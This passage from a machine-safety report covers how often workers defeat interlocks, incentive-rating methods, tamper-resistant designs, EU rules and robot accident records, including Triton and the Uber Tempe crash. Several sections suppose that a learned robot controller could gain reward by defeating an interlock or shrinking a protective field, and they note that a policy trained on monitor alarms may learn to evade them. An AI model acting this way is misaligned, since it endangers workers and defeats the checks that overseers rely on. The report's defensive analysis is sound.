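DGUV carried out another survey between 2020 and 2022, across all industries. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that the 839 respondents put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27.2% on average, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. Comparing this with the earlier 37% doesn't show a decline, because the earlier figure covers safeguards in metalworking and the later one covers machines in every sector. Better evidence of a decline is that 57% of respondents thought people defeated safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, while 19% thought they did so on more. These are opinions, though, and respondents to a survey advertised at safety fairs and on social media may not be typical.

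The figure for wood and metal companies would allow a closer comparison with 2006, but it is 39.6% in the English version and 29.6% in the German original, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. The original is more likely to be correct, which would put the figure below the old 37% rather than above it.

The survey offers firmer evidence on which safeguards people defeat and when. About 45% of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors with interlocks. Only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Respondents most often said that people defeated safeguards while finding and clearing faults (63%). Workers in the example cell are therefore more likely to defeat the door switch than the scanner.

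Where superiors had tolerated a defeat, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Stefan Otto, a machine safety expert at DGUV's research institute, concludes in EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has user-friendly safeguards that people cannot defeat. A link between tolerance and defeats is plausible, but the same people reported both, and a respondent with a low opinion of the company may have overestimated both.

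The Swiss accident insurer Suva surveyed 300 companies and found defeated safeguards in half of them, as Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020) report in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*. They do not say whether Suva inspected the machines or relied on what companies told it. The share of companies with a defeated safeguard can also be much higher than the share of machines with one. If every company had 20 machines and defeats occurred independently, a rate of 3.4% per machine would be enough for half of the companies to have at least one defeated machine. The Swiss result therefore confirms that defeats are widespread but does not support a figure of 27% or 37% of machines.

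### The incentive method in ISO 14119

If people defeat safeguards to save time and effort, designers can look for the tasks to which a safeguard adds the most time or effort. An annex to ISO 14119 gives a method for this, based on a table that DGUV's research institute developed. The designer lists every task on the machine, such as setting up, clearing faults and cleaning, and the operating modes in which people do it. For each task, the designer asks whether someone can do it with the safeguard working, and what would improve without the safeguard. The work might become faster, more precise or less tiring, or the operator might see better.

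If the safeguard makes a task impossible, the designer must change the machine. If the task is possible but defeating the safeguard would bring a benefit, the designer should check whether a more practical safeguard could remove that benefit. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) goes further. It treats a machine as unsafe if it gives people a high incentive to defeat its safeguards, and says companies must not operate such a machine.

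The method cannot predict whether anyone will actually defeat a safeguard, because this also depends on matters such as stress and company culture, which the designer does not know. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah therefore extended it to machines already in use and to safeguards of all kinds. From earlier research they compiled 72 incentives in five groups: ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine or safeguard itself, and corporate climate. A safety specialist marks each incentive as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect, and a spreadsheet then rates the probability of bypassing:

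- "High" means that people already bypass the safeguard and at least half of the incentives present have a significant effect.
- "Significant" means that people already bypass it but fewer than half of the incentives have a significant effect.
- "Moderate" means that nobody bypasses it yet but at least one incentive exists.
- "Low" means that there is no incentive.

The rating is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it is a poor forecast of bypassing. A safeguard that nobody has bypassed yet cannot score above "moderate", even if there are twenty strong incentives to bypass it. The rule can also lower a rating when it ought to rise. If workers bypass a guard and three of the five incentives to do so are strong, the rating is "high". If the specialist then finds two more weak incentives, the rating drops to "significant" because only three of the seven are strong.

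*Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020) describes how researchers first tried the tool on five accident reports. Five safety specialists then applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines in four Quebec plants. Workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities, but the specialists had chosen the machines partly because they knew of bypassing there, so this is not a general rate.

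Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah report 82% satisfaction with the tool, based on 18 "yes" answers out of 22 clear answers from four companies. The questions included whether the tool was easy to use. The answers show that the specialists found the tool helpful, but testing its predictions would require rating safeguards that nobody had bypassed and checking them again a year later.

One of the machines was a robot cell, where people bypassed the stop triggered by opening the enclosure to teach the robot new movements. The tool rated this "high" and gave the same rating to clearing jams on a conveyor, for which the specialist had marked 45 of the 72 incentives.

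### Clearing a jam in the example cell

Clearing a jam is also the obvious task to examine in the example cell. With the interlock working, each jam stops the arm for two minutes, and the cell makes twelve fewer parts. With a spare magnet on the door switch, the worker could reach in while the arm kept moving and watch how the parts get stuck.

At five jams an hour, defeating the interlock could raise output from 300 parts to as many as 360, a gain of 20%. The method does not strictly require a redesign, because the worker can do the job without defeating the interlock, but a 20% gain is a large incentive in a factory with production targets.

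The integrator could reshape the bin so that parts jam only once an hour, and add a hatch through which a worker can free them from outside the fence. The arm would still have to stop while the hatch was open, but if this took only 30 seconds, the cell would lose three parts an hour instead of 60, and defeating the interlock would raise output by less than 1%. For tasks that require someone to watch the arm up close, the integrator could add a mode in which the arm moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a switch.

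### The same incentives for a learned controller

None of these surveys covers learned controllers, and neither do the two incentive methods. Applying them to a policy is therefore an inference, but it rests on a real similarity: reinforcement learning, like the reinforcement that DGUV describes in workers, favours whatever pays off. The same questions about the jam can be put to both:

| Question | Worker | Policy |
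|---|---|---|
| What is the gain without the interlock? | Up to two minutes per jam and a better view | Up to 12 points per jam |
| What means are available? | Hands, tools, spare magnets, access to the wiring | The gripper, the objects it handles, sometimes a network connection |
| What discourages a defeat? | Fear of injury, superiors, inspections | Penalties, if the developers included any in the reward |
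| How many attempts are possible? | A few | Millions, if the simulator models the switch |

Many of the 72 incentives, such as the excitement of taking risks or clothing that catches on a guard, do not apply to a learned policy. But several of the strongest do, including lost time, safeguards that are easy to disable and the absence of any penalty for bypassing them.

The policy's biggest disadvantage compared with a worker is physical ability. Bridging contacts or unscrewing a switch requires tools and dexterity, and an arm bolted to the floor may not reach the switch. The arm in the example cell could not carry out most of the methods in the German cases, though a humanoid robot with two hands might. A worker also understands what a door switch does and can plan how to defeat it. A policy trained by trial and error has to find a way by chance, while a general-purpose model may have learned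 one from its training text.

Who gets hurt matters more than a policy's lack of fear, since most of the surveyed operators were not afraid either. A worker who defeats an interlock to clear a jam is usually among those at risk, but a policy faces no such risk. It gains from defeating the door interlock only when someone opens the door, and a person may then be within reach of the arm.

Because of these differences, the survey percentages do not predict how often learned controllers will defeat interlocks. The incentive method applies better to these controllers, and measuring the gain from defeating an interlock is easier. Designers have to estimate that gain for a worker, but developers can measure it for a policy by running the task in simulation with and without the stops and comparing the scores.

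Developers can also remove this gain without changing the machine, by scoring parts per minute of running time. In an ordinary hour the arm runs for 50 minutes and places 300 parts, or six a minute. With the magnet on the switch it runs for 60 minutes and places 360, also six a minute, so defeating the interlock no longer raises the score. However, stops no longer lower the policy's score either, so the policy is more likely to depend on the scanner.

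## Designs and laws that make tampering difficult or visible

An integrator often has no say in how another company trained the policy, so it may not be able to change the reward. But the integrator controls the cell and can make it tamper-resistant, so that the interlock is hard to alter, or tamper-evident, so that an alteration leaves a trace that someone will find. Some of these measures work quite differently against a robot than against a worker.

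ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current ISO 14119, asks designers to anticipate defeats by hand or with readily available objects, such as coins, adhesive tape, wire and spare actuators. An actuator is the part on the door that operates the switch. In the example cell, it is a magnet. The objects most readily available to the arm are the ones it handles all day, including magnetic part holders, so the integrator should list those first.

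### Mounting and fixings

The simplest measure is to make the switch inaccessible by mounting it out of reach, shielding it or hiding it. Machine safety specialist Görnemann (2016) describes these options from the 2013 edition of the standard in *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119*. If people have a strong incentive to defeat an uncoded switch like the one in the example cell, the designer must take at least one measure from a list that includes these three.

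"Out of reach" normally means out of a person's reach. A worker without a ladder can't touch a switch three metres above the floor, but an arm with a reach of 2.5 metres on a one-metre pedestal can. Hiding the switch also works better against people. A worker who can't see it may not know where to hold a magnet, but a policy that learns by trial can repeat whatever actions prevent the stops, without any information about where the switch is.

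A solid cover works against both, but magnetic fields pass through aluminium and plastic, so the cover must also keep magnets far enough from the switch. Except very close to a small magnet, its field weakens with the cube of the distance. If a part holder's magnet is as strong as the door's, and the cover keeps it three times as far from the switch, its field at the switch is 1/27 as strong. A much more powerful magnet could still hold the contacts closed.

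Permanent fixings, such as rivets, welds or one-way screws, prevent someone from taking the magnet off the door and leaving it beside the switch. They are less reliable against force, since an arm that lifts heavy parts can bend a bracket. The arm stops if it tears off the door switch and breaks the cable, but if it bends the scanner's bracket, the scanner keeps working and monitors the wrong area. Many scanners can therefore also measure the distance to a fixed object, such as a fence post, and switch off their output if that distance changes.

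Covers and fixings make an interlock harder to alter, and a good cover also prevents some false readings. Neither stops an arm from swinging a steel bar out through the trolley opening.

### Coded actuators

A coded switch responds only to an actuator with the right code. In the most common modern design, the actuator contains a radio tag with a number. The switch reads the number and compares it with the one it has stored. A magnetic part holder has no number, so the switch treats the door as open however close the holder is.

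ISO distinguishes three levels of coding by the number of codes available. The table combines these levels with examples from the workplace safety magazine SHP Online and the protective measures that the equipment manufacturer Pilz lists for its radio-coded switches.

| Coding level | Codes available | Examples | Further measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 9 | Magnetic reed switches, reprogrammable radio tags | Permanent fixing, plus hidden or out-of-reach mounting or monitoring of the tag's identity |
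| Medium | 10 to 1,000 | Trapped keys, some radio tags | As for low coding |
| High | More than 1,000 | Uniquely coded radio tags | Permanent fixing |

Euchner's *The way through the standard*, a manufacturer's guide to the 2013 edition, explains that a switch's coding level has no effect on the performance level it can achieve. Euchner sells radio-coded switches in a "multicode" version with low coding and a "unicode" version with high coding. An integrator who looks only at the performance level could therefore choose a low-coded switch, which a worker can defeat with a spare tag.

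Even low coding helps a great deal against a learned controller if the arm never handles a suitable tag, because the controller then can't discover the magnet trick by accident. High coding matters more if the parts or their carriers have compatible tags. With nine equally common codes, a random tag would have a one in nine chance of matching the switch, compared with less than one in 1,000 at the high level.

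Coding does not prevent misuse of the genuine tag, so even a highly coded tag has to stay permanently attached to the door. Coding also does not prevent changes to the safety controller's program or stop the bar from passing through the opening.

### Doors that never open

Workers in the example cell open the door about five times an hour, so a switch that shows it closed all day is suspicious. The safety controller can raise an alarm if the door has not opened for a certain time. If jams occur at random, gaps longer than t hours begin at a rate of

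5 × e⁻⁵ᵗ per hour.

A one-hour limit would cause a false alarm about every 30 hours the cell runs. A two-hour limit would cause one only about every 4,400 hours, but workers might enter ten times with the switch defeated before the alarm sounded.

Some doors stay shut for months, so a long gap between openings is not evidence of tampering. Görnemann reports that where such doors need manual tests, someone must test the interlock at least once a month at performance level (PL) e and at least once a year at PL d with redundant channels. These tests are mainly meant to find faults that have accumulated unnoticed. With yearly tests, a magnet used to defeat the interlock could stay in place for almost a year.

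A second switch of a different kind can reveal a false reading much sooner, because the safety controller stops the arm when the two disagree. The 2013 edition recommends such plausibility checks as an extra measure for some types of switch.

Monitoring can also remove the gain from defeating an interlock. Görnemann describes a rule for electromagnetic door locks, which a person can pull open with enough force. After a forced opening, the machine must stay stopped for about ten minutes or until someone repairs or replaces the lock. If the example cell stopped for ten minutes after every detected defeat, it would lose 60 parts each time, as many as it gains in an hour with the magnet in place.

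If the policy continues to learn, that penalty could favour any behaviour that avoids the alarm. The policy might learn to leave the door switch alone, but it might also learn to lift the magnet away once every two hours. Discarding every run that triggered the alarm would have the same effect. A monitor therefore provides better evidence of a defeat if nobody has used its alarms to train or select the policy.

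### Cutting the power

In the example cell, a stop signal makes the contactors cut the motors' power, whatever the task controller does. Many newer drives have a function called safe torque off, which leaves the main supply connected but disables the circuit that switches the drive's transistors. The motor needs precisely timed switching to turn, so without it the motor produces no torque, whatever command the task controller sends.

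This holds for any policy, but it covers only what happens after the stop signal. If a magnet holds the door switch closed, no signal arrives. If someone has loaded a smaller protective field into the safety controller, the signal comes too late. In a small cell, a safety relay without a user program can replace the programmable safety controller, leaving no program or field settings there to alter. But the relay can handle only simple logic, and the scanner still has its own settings.

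A trapped-key system can make false door readings irrelevant, even if the arm has left magnets on the door frame. In one arrangement, the worker turns a key to cut the power, which frees the key to unlock the door. The lock holds that key while the door is open, and the worker takes a second, personal key from the lock into the cell. Nobody can restore the power until both keys are back in place.

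ISO counts uncontrolled spare and master keys as readily available objects, so the protection depends on how well the company controls its keys. The procedure also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to each of five jams an hour, the cell makes 15 fewer parts an hour and workers have one more reason to look for a spare key. None of these circuits protects a worker outside the fence, because the swinging bar doesn't trigger them.

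### Protecting the settings

Because the safety controller determines when the contactors get current, its program and settings need protection too. A physical key switch is one of the strongest options. In the "run" position, the controller rejects changes, and an engineer must go to the cabinet and turn the key to "program" before loading anything. A humanoid robot might turn the key, however, if somebody leaves it in the lock. No software can bypass the switch if it physically interrupts the circuit that writes to memory, but altered software could ignore it if the controller's software merely reads the key's position.

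A password is a weaker barrier, because a model that maintains the cell's software may find the password in a shared file. Giving the model read-only access to the safety settings is safer than giving it an engineer's password and an instruction not to use it.

A checksum reveals changes without preventing them. The safety controller calculates a short number from its whole configuration, and the integrator records it when the cell goes into service. If someone later alters the protective field, the number should no longer match. With a 32-bit checksum, a random change has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the number the same. But someone who can edit the file freely can adjust unused parts of it until the old number reappears. Cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256 make this practically impossible. With either method, somebody has to compare the number with a copy that the task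 controller cannot edit.

If the firmware, the controller's built-in software, were altered, it could also display the old checksum regardless of the configuration. Manufacturers can make such an alteration harder by signing each firmware version with a secret key and having the controller refuse to load any version whose signature fails the check. The check does not detect changes made to memory after the firmware has loaded, and it cannot show whether a protective field that an integrator loaded correctly is too small.

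The task controller still needs to know when the arm has stopped. It can receive this information over a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the safety controller's end and only a receiver at the other. A model running on the task controller cannot send anything back along that link. In many cells, however, the task controller also has to send the safety controller some information, such as which of several protective fields to use or how much a part weighs. The integrator can then limit the connection to a few fixed messages and have the safety controller verify them with its own sensors, such as a scale in the gripper.

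All these measures protect settings. They leave the magnet and the bar as they were.

### Logs and who reads them

A log can record every door opening, stop, password entry and change of settings. But a task controller that can edit the log can erase evidence of tampering, so the safety controller should write the log and send each entry over a one-way link to a separate computer.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each new hash h depends on the previous one and on the new entry e:

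hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

H is a cryptographic hash function. Changing entry 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every hash after it. A person or program that controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a copy of the latest hash has to be kept out of their reach. Without that copy, the most recent entries are also easy to delete, because the shortened chain is still consistent. Regular entries, say one a minute even when nothing happens, make missing entries easier to spot.

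A hash chain shows whether anyone changed an entry after the safety controller wrote it, but not whether the entry was true. If a magnet beside the switch made an open door register as closed, the log would contain hours of unaltered but false entries. To detect the tampering, a reader would have to notice that the log no longer showed the door's usual openings.

The person who reads the log also needs enough time to do it and no reason to ignore what they find. A shift supervisor with a production target is a poor choice, given how often companies in the German survey tolerated defeats. A safety specialist from outside the production line would be better. If that person reads the log once a week and the cell runs around the clock, workers could enter 840 times without protection before anyone noticed. Checking every eight hours would reduce that to 40 times. An automatic comparison can shorten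 the delay to minutes, but someone must still investigate its alarms.

### What EU law will require

Several of these measures become legal duties on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) starts to apply. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical to a machine's compliance with safety requirements and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Manufacturers must give the same protection to hardware that carries signals relevant to accessing that software. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.

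The machine must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in the software and of any change to the software or its configuration. This wording suits learned controllers because nobody has to establish who made a change or why. If the maintenance model in the example cell loads a smaller protective field, the machine must collect evidence of the change, even if the model used a valid password and a manager had asked it to reduce downtime.

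Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, where appropriate to the risks. This clause poorly fits a policy that learned to leave a magnet by the door, because the policy is neither malicious nor a third party. A neighbouring clause fits better because it prohibits both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. That clause expressly covers the machine's learning phase and requires the manufacturer to set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. The Regulation has further rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour, including one year of records of safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems.

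Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is placed on the market or put into service. The log must remain available for five years after each upload, but exclusively to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Neither section requires anybody to read it before then. An accident investigator could use the log to find out when a protective field shrank, but checking it on the day of the change would protect workers better.

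The physical rules are more general. Guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and fixed guards must open only with tools. The Regulation does not prescribe coded switches or a coding level. Standards such as ISO 14119 cover these details. According to IBF Solutions, designers following its 2025 European edition should consider foreseeable defeat when they position switches.

The Regulation also leaves a gap because it excludes machinery that manufacturers design specially for research and temporary use in laboratories. A policy could therefore learn to defeat an interlock in an exempt laboratory cell before a company installs that policy in a factory robot that must comply.

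### China's proposed robot identities

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would require each humanoid robot to have a tamper-proof identifier. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the aim is to trace any ethics incident to whoever is responsible. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December, so the requirements may still change.

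An identifier can establish which robot hurt someone, who built it and who operated it. If hundreds of robots shared a policy, it could also help investigators find the others, provided the records linked each robot to its software version. But an identifier does not record whether an interlock was working. The planned companion standards on data recording and cryptography could do more to reveal tampering, depending on what they require robots to record and who may change those records.

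### Triton and the key left in the wrong position

A 2017 attack on the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia tested several of these measures. Intruders installed malware, now known as Triton, that targeted the controllers that shut down the process when conditions become dangerous. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the attackers designed the malware to stop the safety systems from functioning while making them appear to operate normally.

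Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The intruders entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017 and later reached the network that ran the plant. On 2 June, the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller and halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and production resumed a week later. On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days. The attack caused no physical damage, but the company lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue.

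The controllers had a physical key switch, but Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by an industrial security company, found that it was set to "program" while the plant was running. A US government advisory, ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), confirms that the malware needed this setting to deploy its payload, so the attackers could not have altered the controllers this way with the key in "run".

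Keeping the key in "run" would have given the intruders far less time to tamper with the controller. They would still have been on the network, though, and could have waited until an engineer next turned the key to "program". If engineers program a safety controller for two hours a month, the key needs to be in "program" for about 0.3% of the time. The advisory recommends locked cabinets and an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in "program". The alarm helps only if the key is normally in "run", because operators soon stop noticing an alarm that is always on.

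The software protections were weaker. Dragos notes that safety controllers of this kind typically had two built-in emergency accounts that the owner could not control. The manufacturer's newer models removed them and added certificates that the controller and the engineer's computer use to verify each other's identity. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the product. The later advisory lists two vulnerabilities that investigators found while studying the malware. Keeping the key in "run" would have protected the refinery even before anyone knew about those flaws.

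The attack was stopped partly by luck. The safety controllers use redundant processors that compare their programs, and a mismatch in August triggered the shutdown. FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the mismatch to bugs in the malware. Without those bugs, the altered program might have matched across the processors, much as both contacts in the example cell's door switch give the same reading when a magnet is beside them.

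The June shutdown was a sign of tampering that people noticed but misunderstood. In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who responded to the second shutdown, calls the first a missed opportunity. Investigators in June did mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs of the attack before the August shutdown and considers 14 of them relatively likely to be noticed. Its analysts knew what to look for, but the June shutdown was hardly subtle, and the intruders still kept their access for another two months.

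Triton was a planned attack by skilled people, so it does not indicate how likely a learned controller is to attempt something similar. It does show that a built-in protection can fail because someone left a key in the convenient position. A general-purpose model that maintains a robot cell might start with the access that these intruders had to steal. Technicians who find an unexplained stop in such a cell should check the safety configuration as well as the wiring.

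### When there is no tampering to find

Even if the integrator installs a uniquely coded door switch, keeps the key in "run" and sends every log entry to a computer that the task controller cannot reach, the arm could still learn to swing a steel bar out through the trolley opening. If the bar hit a worker, an inspector would afterwards find the seals unbroken, the checksum correct and the log complete, because the robot never touched the interlock.

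## Accident and incident records

When a robot hurts someone without tampering with its interlock, the injury may be the only evidence that anything went wrong. Government agencies and insurers have collected records of robot injuries for decades, but these records contain far more about what the injured person was doing than about whether a safeguard was present and working.

### Deaths and injuries in national records

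*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years, found by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless". The number barely changed from one five-year period to the next. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it hit or crushed the person. Only seven of the robots were mobile.

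At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was maintaining the robot. The records describe the work in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those it was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. According to the later German survey, people defeat safeguards most often while finding and clearing faults, but that does not show that anyone had defeated one in these 12 cases. The records mention maintenance in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Part of the increase may be due to better records, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011.

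According to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, employers it covers have been required since 2015 to report any amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the typical injuries were finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, and the injuries were mainly leg and foot fractures.

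Compensation claims also capture milder injuries. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims involving robots, 85% of which led to no more than seven days off work. Many of the claims had little to do with a robot's movements. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips.

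The number of Ohio claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have contributed. But the claims don't include the number of robots in use or the hours people spent near them, and workplace injuries of all kinds became less common in the United States during those years. The decline is therefore encouraging for robot safety overall, but it is weak evidence that any particular safeguard works.

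South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. All but 14 happened in manufacturing.

### How often a safeguard was missing or bypassed

None of these figures measures how often someone had removed or bypassed a safeguard. In Layne's study, 10 of the 41 descriptions mention a robotic cell, a cage or a curtain, but a mention does not show whether the safeguard was working.

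The Ohio claims have the same gap. Suresh and colleagues classed the robot as uncaged in 336 claims and caged in 150, and could not tell in the other 590. The true share of uncaged robots could be anywhere from 31% to 86%. Even an exact figure would not measure the share of missing safeguards, because a robot that works safely beside people may not need a cage, and a caged robot may have a defeated door switch. The claim descriptions are only one to three sentences long. In one case, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel rolled over the worker's hand. The description does not include the reason the worker had to reach under a vehicle that could still move.

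Researchers also have trouble finding the accidents. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) told Claims Journal (2019) that there were no standard codes for robot-related injuries. Researchers therefore search for keywords and read the results one by one. In Ohio, 2,399 claims matched the keywords, but fewer than half involved a robot. The search would have missed a claim that referred to a robot only as "the loader".

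Even deaths can be overlooked. *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a US government report, described a recent death as the country's first documented robot-related fatality. But Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm at a car plant struck and killed a worker, then kept operating for half an hour before anyone found the body.

NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* acknowledges that injury data systems lack details of how robot accidents happened, and recommends investigating individual cases to obtain them. Such investigations can show how a safeguard failed to protect someone, but not how common that failure is.

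### Inside a guarded cell

The 1985 report noted that the barrier around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against unintentional entry. Workers also deliberately entered robot cells in several later accidents.

*Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an OSHA case summary in The Machine Record's online accident register, describes an employee who went into a machine in February 2019 to find a fault in a laser and closed the interlocked door behind them. The robot arm then struck the employee and ruptured their intestines. A door switch detects only whether the door is closed, so it would have given a correct reading with the employee inside. A reset button outside the fence, like the one in the example cell, prevents such an accident only if the person pressing it checks the cell first.

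In March 2018, a 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor inside a cell and asked the operator to restart the robots to test the repair. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reports that the employee watched two full cycles safely, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, where the arm came down and killed them. The summary mentions no interlock, so the cell may have lacked one, or somebody may have bypassed it for the test.

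Court documents give a much fuller account of the death of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan trailer hitch factory. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes the sequence of events that both sides considered most likely.

The assembly line had six zones with retractable walls between them. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button at its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped, and its walls rose to keep out robots from the neighbouring zones, which continued to run. The worker then put a lock on the open door to keep it from closing.

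On 7 July 2015, a robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 to pick up a hitch. The hitch was crooked in its fixture, and the robot stopped with its arm across the wall. When Holbrook entered zone 150, the robots there lost power as intended, but the arm blocked the wall from rising.

To free the arm, Holbrook had to steer it with a control panel from inside zone 140. She climbed over the wall, which stood only 94 centimetres above a platform on her side, instead of going around to the zone's door as she should have. Because she had not used the door, zone 140 still had power and its wall to zone 130 stayed down. After she moved the stuck arm, sensors apparently registered an occupied fixture as empty, an error that a shift of four millimetres could cause. A robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head.

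Nobody had tampered with the door interlock, but Holbrook reached the hazard without triggering it, much as the swinging bar reaches a worker outside the scanner's field. The accident also shows that a robot can disable a safeguard without learning anything, since the arm blocked the wall by stopping in the wrong place.

Within hours, a new program shut down all the zones involved whenever anyone opened one of their doors. This would have protected Holbrook, because she had already opened the door to zone 150. But every entry now stops more of the line, which gives workers a stronger incentive to avoid the door.

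Prodomax, the company that built the line, argued that no manufacturer can fully protect a user who is determined to evade the safety devices. The judge accepted that this might be true but found that Prodomax had foreseen this particular misuse, because its engineering manager testified that the lowered walls were meant to keep people from climbing between zones. The judge therefore let the product liability claims proceed, without deciding whether the design was defective. A similar dispute over a learned controller would be harder to settle, because a manufacturer could more plausibly say that it had not foreseen the robot's workaround.

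### The Uber test car in Tempe

The closest well-documented case to a learned controller operating without its safeguard is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a public road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. Such systems typically learn to recognise objects from labelled examples, while engineers write the rules for emergency braking.

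*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes two engineering decisions that affected the car's braking. Uber had restricted emergency braking by its own driving system. With Volvo's help, it had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

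Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. After each change it did not use her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

At that point the system held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve hard for no reason. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. However, the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. The car hit Herzberg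 at 63 kilometres per hour.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly it could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the start of the delay, within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed to around 50 kilometres per hour. If the brakes could have reached the maximum allowed force instantly, the impact speed would have been just under 30 kilometres per hour.

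Volvo's own system might have prevented the collision. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements in which the system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The real car was also travelling at about the top speed at which the system was designed to handle pedestrians.

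Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching the Volvo system off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so either system could misinterpret the other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018), gave a better-known explanation, that emergency braking was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report attributes the delay in Uber's own system, but not the decision to disable Volvo's, to concern about false alarms.

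After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. The incompatibility was therefore solvable, and Uber had tested on public roads before solving it.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB considered her inattention the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. People who watch a machine work correctly that often tend to pay less attention, so she was a weak replacement for automatic braking.

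The crash is relevant to robots with learned controllers because an integrator could also have to choose whether to disable an existing safeguard that interferes with a new controller. However, the software did not learn to disable Volvo's braking, and a car's emergency brake is not a safety-rated interlock.

### Humanoid robots

The evidence about humanoid robots is weaker. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes a video from China in which a humanoid accidentally kicks a child during a martial arts show, without causing serious harm. Three months later, an engineer in China narrowly escaped serious injury when a robot from the Chinese company Unitree kicked out during a test, according to *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (iefimerida.gr, 2026). Footage of a kick cannot show whether the robot had a working protective stop,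 or whether a learned policy or a programmed routine was moving its leg.

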